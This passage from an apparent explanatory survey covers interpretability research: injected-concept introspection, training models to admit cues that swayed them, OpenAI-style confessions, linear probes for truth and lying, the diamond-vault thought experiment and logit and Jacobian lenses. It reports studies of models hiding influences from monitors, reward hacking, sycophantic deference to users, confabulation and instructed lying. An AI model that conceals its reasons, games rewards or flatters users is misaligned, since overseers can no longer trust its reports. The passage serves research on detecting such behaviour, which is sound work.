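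Injecting any strong vector might push a model towards "yes". The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because it comes from trials with no injection. One replication did find that steering made a Mistral model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. However, the same researcher found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer. In Gemma, 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts triggered detection both when the researchers steered from the first concept towards the second and when they steered the opposite way, a result that a single "yes" direction could not produce.

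Even if models can detect injections, that does not show they can identify why they gave a particular answer. Models often detect that something is unusual but name the wrong concept. *Latent Introspection* also cites work in which models could not reliably distinguish an altered activation from a matching change in the prompt, so they may be detecting only that something is unusual.

A reasoning model can also invent a conversation history to explain an injected concept. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write a haiku about a quark while they injected the concept "antibiotic". Even when they warned it about the true topic, the model claimed in its chain of thought that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics. It then wrote about antibiotics.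 Here, more reasoning gave the model more opportunity to justify the false belief.

### Training a model to credit its cues

If models usually fail to report an influence when asked, developers can try to train them to report it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started from the hint test. They looked for questions where a cue had changed a small Llama model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. A Claude model then edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue, making it follow the cue and adding an explicit acknowledgment of this. The researchers trained Llama on these edited examples and on others in which the cue had made no difference.

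The training used only two kinds of cue. On five other kinds, the rate at which the model credited a cue that had influenced it rose from 8% to 43%. Turpin and colleagues then tempted the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. If $c$ is the rate at which a cue influences the answer and $v$ the rate at which the model credits it, the rate of undetected influence is

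$$u = c\,(1-v).$$

Cues determined nearly every answer by the end, so $c$ was about 1. The model trained to credit cues did so 94% of the time, leaving 6% undetected. A model without that training left 88% undetected. A third model, first trained to ignore cues, learned to follow them anyway and left 99% undetected.

The reward depended only on the answer, so disclosing the use of a cue did not directly increase it. Turpin and colleagues attribute the rise to the earlier training, which had made open use of cues more common. They suggest this made it easier for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

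The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when cues decide every answer, a model can score high by always crediting them. Midway through reinforcement learning, the model distinguished influential cues from others with a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%, but this later fell to 57%. The model also became vaguer. Early on, it often named both the cued answer and the answer the evidence supported, but later it tended to say only that it had noticed a hint. It sometimes claimed that its data indicated an answer when the prompt contained no cue. On three kinds of cue left out of the reinforcement learning, cues influenced the answer undetected in 15% of responses, compared with 63% without the extra training.

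Turpin and colleagues also warn that, with harder exploits, a model that has learned to write about loopholes may find ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts designed a reward that distinguishes cues that change a model's answer from cues that don't. Their method runs a model on the same question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the cued version and predicts the answer to the uncued one. If the cue is a professor's opinion and it changed the answer, the chain of thought should let the simulator work that out. If the opinion didn't change the answer, claiming in the chain of thought that it did would mislead the simulator.

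When the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its own chain of thought, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely, but it does not penalize following the professor.

Hase and Potts used the g-mean to measure how well the simulator detected influence. The g-mean is the square root of the score that OpenAI used in its monitoring tests of Astra. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the g-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with under 3% false alarms. The low false-alarm rate shows that the model did not simply credit the cue every time. Training also worked far better than prompting, although Qwen3-235B disclosed more when the prompt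 described the test in detail.

In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut after he had said he would have it in the morning, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it minor and agreed. After training, it explained why eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, said it would normally answer that it was wrong, and wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

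The method did much less for ordinary explanations. Hase and Potts also tested it on related questions without planted cues, such as ones that changed "most" to "least" or asked about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points on these questions, with no gain on MMLU. On two of four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from its reasoning.

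Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on these cues raised Qwen3-235B's g-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Training on cues also did not carry over to the ordinary explanations. The models seem to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than influences in general.

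### Explaining the computation itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability experiments. In one task, the target model answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". A copy of the model learned to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another task, the copy learned to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different prompt. In a third, it learned to describe the text that activates a given internal feature.

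Ordinary models did very poorly on the hint task. Without training for the task, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers changed. After training, it got both parts of the prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained to explain Qwen. On the activation-replacement task, Qwen3-8B scored 64.0% and the Llama model scored 54.1%.

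Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But other models can share the advantage. When they trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, its close relatives did as well as it did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Having activations similar to the target model's helps, and it also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score at describing held-out features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own final score.

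There is a simpler explanation for part of the result on hints. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working on the question and seeing which option it favours. This is an advantage over Llama, but the copy can then predict the effect of a hint without recalling how the original model used it. The activation-replacement task is harder to explain this way, because a model does not normally encounter such a replacement.

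Training also produces an explainer that differs from the model it explains. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed, so the explainer describes that model as it was before training. A fixed target makes the explainer's statements easier to check, but the explainer is not quite explaining itself. Li and colleagues advise checking the statements against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

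### Confessions

Most of these methods train models on influences that researchers already know about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do without this knowledge. A version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer and then, on request, a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

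A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that a model can use to turn itself in (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required count, whatever its real length. The first sentence was labelled 12 but has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the length requirement.

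Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

In the most encouraging experiment, the model learned to exploit a weak judge when writing its main answers, so their true quality fell. The same judge scored its confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest report with evidence is easier to write than a consistent invented one.

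That explanation is plausible for a miscounted sentence, because the evidence is in the transcript and another model could have counted the words and written much the same confession. But when a model doesn't mention something that influenced its answer, a false account may be as easy to write as a true one, and as convincing to the judge. OpenAI says that most missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A model can't confess a cause it doesn't recognize, however strongly training rewards honesty. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computation and data.

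### A recovered reason or a better story?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, offer a way to describe these methods together. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They propose scoring a group of related prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ together, and maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big],$$

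where $\phi$ is higher when the responses are consistent with one another. One of the responses can be the model's description of itself, and the others its behaviour. If the model says that a professor's opinion decided its answer, removing the opinion should change the answer.

A model can pass this test without revealing the reason it had before training. When a model's description of its behaviour is wrong, training can either correct the description or change the behaviour to match it. Pres and colleagues consider changing the behaviour useful in its own right, as a way to make models behave as they say they do, but it does not recover a hidden reason. The trained model in the doughnut example may be reporting a deference it already had before training, or it may have learned to find its own answer first and then defer. Either would let the simulator predict its behaviour.

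Consistency training can also reward unwanted behavior. Pres and colleagues note that a model might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they cite experiments in which consistency training made deliberately flawed models more sycophantic. They recommend combining consistency training with other training objectives.

A description of a model's method can predict every answer and still be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it used the schoolbook method of addition would pass any test that compared it with correct answers, because that method always gives the right sum. Only examining the model's mistakes or changing its activations could show that it used another method.

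To tell whether a model is reporting its actual reasons or giving a story it learned in training, researchers need to test its explanations on influences unlike those in the training, check that it doesn't mention cues that had no effect, and compare its explanations with those of another model that has read the same transcript. If the other model does equally well, the first may be inferring its reasons rather than reporting them. The most direct test is to change the internal state that an explanation describes, while leaving the text alone, and see whether the explanation changes too. Lindsey's injections do this for single concepts. Training models to acknowledge the cues that influenced them has so far shown mainly that what they say predicts their answers. That is enough for a monitor looking for that kind of influence, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reached its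 answer.

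## Can classifiers trained on activations show that a model knows more than it says?

Researchers can also look for the missing information in the model's activations instead of its own account. They usually do this with a probe, a classifier trained on those activations. Probes have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer while it was still reasoning, for example. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information it predicts, but not that the model uses that information or that its text hides it. Researchers disagree about how much models know but do not say.

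### From an activation to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With $x$ for the activation, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and save the activations. Then, without changing the model, they adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

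Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and training the probe has produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A statement with the activation $(2, 1)$ gets a total of $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, so $p$ is about 0.88. One with the activation $(1, 3)$ gets $2 - 3 - 1 = -2$, so $p$ is about 0.12. Activations with a total of zero lie on the line $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the probe labels statements true on the side where the total is positive. In a real model, the line becomes a flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weight vector is at right angles to that boundary, which is why researchers talk about a "truth direction".

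They usually score a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score $s^+$ than a randomly chosen negative one, $s^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

If three true statements score 2, 1 and −1 and two false ones score 0 and −2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding 100 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and still label every example true.

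### Succeeding for the wrong reason

A probe with thousands of weights can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then created a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

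A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

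Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they look nothing like natural language and that a lookup table, with nothing learned, solves them as well as any probe could. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score, which was meant to measure only the probe, therefore also depends on the activations.

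Probes for truth or reasoning are mostly linear, which limits how much they can memorize, but their labels may correlate with something visible in the text. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting something any reader could see. They can also test the probe on a different kind of data, where that correlation no longer holds.

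In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (abductive means inferring the best explanation), and the probe was right 100% of the time. But each type of question came from its own dataset, so a probe that identified the dataset would get the same score. When they removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

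The type of reasoning and the dataset coincided exactly, so removing one was bound to remove the other. The model may therefore still represent types of reasoning despite that fall. The experiment shows only that this common design cannot separate reasoning type from dataset, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A better test would need all three kinds of reasoning in the same format.

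Steering along a probe's direction can test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Sahoo and colleagues also steered along random directions with the same strength, because any strong steering can disrupt a model. Steering from one type of reasoning towards another scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. This difference could easily be due to chance.

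### The diamond in the vault

Training a probe requires labels, and people can label only what they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center illustrated the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in place. But a plan could let a robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the robber will do this.

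The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on simple cases that people understand, but two very different reporters would give the same answers on those cases and so have the same training loss. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

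This is a thought experiment about the worst case, and it does not show which reporter would result from training. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but it could fail similarly if the model's activations already represent what people believe and the probe detects those beliefs instead of the truth.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It first subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to minimize

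$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy both.

Across ten datasets and five of the six models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time (the sixth model had trained on some of the test data). The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the result closest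 to their goal, but it comes from only one model because most of the others were not misled.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes the first term $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because the smaller of the two probabilities is always 0. In the animal example, the probe has a perfect loss even though it answers every question according to whether the question mentions an animal.

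The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another version, the probes learned the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everybody copies. The prompt included her opinion of each review, which was assigned at random.

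The Alice result is an experimental counterpart of the human simulator, since the probe tracked what someone believed rather than what was true. The distractions were deliberately prominent, and CCS did work on the original prompts. But anyone using CCS has to assume that truth is the most prominent difference left after the "Yes" and "No" endings are accounted for. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an implicit assumption of the method, and nobody can check it on questions without known answers.

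### Alice tells the truth and Bob does not

To test whether probes follow the truth when a model's output does not, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training each of eight base models separately on twelve tasks. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, when a "Bob" prompt asked whether a review was positive, the model's answer depended on whether the review contained any of 2,000 positive words.

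In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tried them on Bob's hardest. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

Probes trained on each character's own labels gave the two reference scores, which averaged 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice. The best method, a labelled probe that compared the activations for both possible answers, scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than the training ones.

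This is less surprising in the arithmetic tasks. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so the model had to work out the true sum to answer as Bob. Tasks where the model could answer as Bob without working out the truth provide better evidence. In one, the question was whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Bob only looked for negative words such as "not" and "never", and the same probe still recovered 86% of the gap.

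Probes on the middle layers still predicted the correct answer when the prompt named Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on Alice's questions, a rule that needs no examples of Bob.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including those that a person supposedly could not label. This is a serious failure for the method, because training without labels was meant to make use of those questions.

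Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to detect Bob that does not require a truth direction. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a similar approach to the vault problem, distinguishing the usual reason for predicting a video of a safe diamond from an unusual one, such as tampering.

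These models are an easy case. Each had learned the truth in its original training, and light fine-tuning then taught it to answer differently when the prompt contained a name. A model whose false answers came from its whole training might have no separate record of the right ones.

### The case for hidden knowledge

Ordinary models are not trained to answer like Bob, but several groups have reported that they too know more than they say. The best-known early claim came from Orgad and colleagues (2024), who probed the activations at the exact tokens of an answer and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one (recounted in Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*). Their probes worked across similar tasks but not very different ones, so they concluded that a model encodes truthfulness in several ways rather than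 one.

In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues proposed a measure of hidden knowledge. They paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and counted how often a score ranked the correct one higher. Scores from the model's activations did better than its own token probabilities. Villuri and colleagues give the average relative gap as 40%, which is equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. In some cases the internal score ranked every pair correctly even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. "Knowing" here means recognizing a right answer that someone else supplies. A model can know an answer in this sense without concealing it, just as people often recognize a name they cannot recall.

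*Revealing economic facts* (2025) compared the figures that models wrote for economic statistics with estimates from a linear formula applied to their activations. A few dozen labelled examples were often enough to make the formula more accurate than the written figures, especially for less common statistics. Some of this advantage could come from the examples, which give information about the likely range of values. But that would not explain why the formula was also more accurate on a statistic for which it had no labelled examples.

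Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven open models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that had no solution, because an essential fact was missing or two facts conflicted. Models often invent answers to unsolvable problems. The researchers trained one probe on the models' activations to predict whether a problem was solvable, which they call knowledge, and another to predict whether the model's text would treat it as solvable, which they call verbalization.

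The knowledge probes had an AUROC of 0.655 to 0.872, and the verbalization probes had an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.937. The two probes' directions were related but distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.65 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). When a model invented a solution instead of declining to answer, the verbalization score changed more than the knowledge score. Hints in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable also changed the verbalization score more. In Gemma-4-31B, a strong hint reversed only the verbalization probe's classification on 55.2% of unsolvable problems, and only the knowledge probe's on 8.4%.

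Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change what a model says and not what it knows. This result follows partly from how they trained the probes. Both probes learned from responses to all the prompts together. A hint never changes whether a problem is solvable, so training rewarded the knowledge probe for ignoring hints, while the verbalization probe had to track what the response said. The knowledge labels also came from the dataset rather than from evidence of what the model believed, so the knowledge probe may be detecting traces of how the problems were altered. These problems with the method do not explain the steering result as easily, since pushing the activations along the probes' directions made models better at declining unsolvable problems.

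### How much the output already contains

Villuri and colleagues found a case in which a model's activations appeared to contain information that was entirely missing from its answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single change made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, but a probe trained on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data.

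The researchers then ranked the conclusions by the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. YES always scored higher than NO, but the margin was generally larger when the conclusion was valid. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to NO. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mainly because they moved the margins back to the threshold.

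Most of the hidden knowledge was therefore in the output probabilities, and the probe added only 0.076 to the AUROC. It added 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A little knowledge did remain hidden, since the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly.

Part of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions, since a false one can sound odd. A probe still reached 0.817 when the model was given conclusions without their premises. Villuri and colleagues therefore devised a task in which wording could not help. An ant starts at a point on a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must judge whether a statement of its final position is true. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe scored exactly 0.500 from the statement alone.

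With four to six moves, which the model could not track silently, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. The small model's activations thus held some information about the ant's position that did not reach its output, and the gap between probe and margin was wider than in the logic task. It is reassuring that the probe nearly failed on the longer paths, where there was little for it to find.

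They also repeated the more usual experiment, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer is correct. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could see that something was wrong. An experiment that doesn't compare the probe with visible features cannot show that the knowledge was hidden.

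The choice of output baseline matters just as much. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions, then used the result to score new answers. On a set of school science questions, this method beat five small models' own output probabilities by up to 32 percentage points. But the baseline scored each answer by the probability of its text given only the question. Listing all the options in the prompt might have improved the baseline's score.

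The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the method raised one model's accuracy from 29% to 80%. Misconceptions are often repeated in text, so a model may well give one a high probability while representing it as false. But the gain depended on training on TruthfulQA's own questions. In the three smallest models, a direction trained on science questions added only 5 to 13 points, while one trained on TruthfulQA added 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent truthfulness and factual correctness separately. The direction trained on TruthfulQA may also reflect how the true answers in that test tend to be worded.

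Other comparisons have found gains similar in size to those Villuri and colleagues found. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to everything available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task it hardly helped, because the output was already nearly sufficient. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of what probes detected across 14 models. The remainder varied with the model's architecture and training, and no output-based measure could recover it.

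### Different meanings of "knows" and "says"

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a model saying something. Villuri and colleagues do not consider a verdict hidden if it shows in the output probabilities, although it is hidden from a user who sees only the word YES. Xiros and colleagues compare the model's knowledge with its written text, so their results do not conflict with the finding that output probabilities contain most of what a probe can find.

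The threshold explanation also cannot account for Gekhman's average gap of 40%. That measure compares rankings, which a misplaced threshold doesn't change, and it already counts token probabilities as external knowledge. The 40% gap on open questions and the gain of 0.008 on yes-or-no questions may both be right, because the tasks differ. The judgement on a yes-or-no question depends on a single margin, while the probability of a longer answer also depends on its wording, which a probe trained on labelled answers can learn to ignore.

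A probe that predicts a model's errors may only have learned which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's activations and others read a different model's, and on the standard test both did about equally well. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge a model had.

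Probing for correctness is also difficult because a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. They found that the activations for one kind of false answer largely overlapped with those for true answers, so the usual detectors failed on it. The activations for another kind formed separate clusters, and those answers were easy to detect.

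*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether the model decides to refuse or make something up. Correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it, but the activations must encode the model's decision because they produce it. In the paper's experiments, adding activations to prompt-based predictions of correctness improved them by about 3 percentage points or less. The same reasoning favours probes for what influenced a model's answer, such as the ones Mirtaheri and Belkin trained to predict whether a hint would change it, because any such influence must pass through the activations.

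### Probes for lying

A false answer is a lie only if the model had the right one, so anyone building a lie detector also faces the problem of hidden knowledge. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several probes for deception in 2025. For the simplest, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they asked a model "Are you being deceptive?" with no other context and took the difference between its activations for the replies "Yes" and "No". To judge a response, they scored each of its tokens along that direction and combined the scores.

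Based on their experiments, they used this probe in the opposite direction from the one expected. The direction therefore cannot simply represent an admission of deception, and its meaning depends on the cases they used to check it.

The easiest way to collect lies for training a probe is to tell a model to lie or to play a character who does. But a probe trained on these examples can learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the falsehood. Spontaneous lies, in which a model misleads a user without being asked to, involve no such instruction, so a high score on instructed lies is weak evidence that a probe would catch spontaneous ones. Role-play can instead produce false positives, because a model speaking as a character may say false things without deceiving anyone, and a probe for falsehood would flag them.

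*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* retested these probes alongside others and found failures on role-play and reliance on spurious correlations. As a remedy, it proposes a new probe trained on elementary facts, such as the locations of cities, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements, with answers that conflict with the instructions.

Testing classifiers on spontaneous lies remains a problem even with better training data. Researchers would need examples in which nobody told the model to lie, and evidence that it was not simply mistaken. Alice's answers provided that evidence for the quirky models, but a model in ordinary use has no equivalent set of answers to compare with.

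## Which unspoken words can be read from a model's middle layers?

A lens converts an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, so a lens can reveal one they weren't looking for, whereas a probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect.

### Applying the last step early

After its last layer, a model rescales the activation (normalization) and multiplies it by a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer. With $h_l$ for the activation at layer $l$,

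$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)\big),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This works at all because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so activations have the same length throughout the model. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the lens gave generic continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

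The logit lens does badly in early layers because layers change how the residual stream encodes information. An early activation may represent "spider" along a different direction from the one the final step decodes, in which case the output is gibberish. On a question whose answer depended on the planet Mars, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" through more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

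One remedy is to train a correction for each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) fitted each correction to the model's final prediction, and the resulting tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did. But someone looking for unspoken steps wants the words that come before the output. On the Mars question, the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers onwards, and ranked "Mars" below it.

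### From a small nudge to a list of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this training with a measurement of how changes in a middle-layer activation affect the final layer's activation. If raising one number in the middle-layer activation by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer's activation by 0.03, the ratio is 3. The Jacobian is the table of these ratios for every pair of middle-layer and final-layer numbers, in the limit of very small changes.

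A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes two things: what the activation generally disposes the model to say, and what the model happens to do with it in that prompt. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where they measured its effect, which could be the same position or any later one. The average covers a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and produces one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies that matrix before the model's usual final step:

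$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ changes nothing.

Suppose the lens averages the effects of a nudge towards "spider" over 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, about counting legs, the nudge raises the score for "eight" by 6 and the score for "spider" by 1. In each of the other 999, it raises the score for "spider" by 1 and has no effect on "eight". The average effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.006 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider", even though the nudge raised the score for "eight" more in the prompt about legs.

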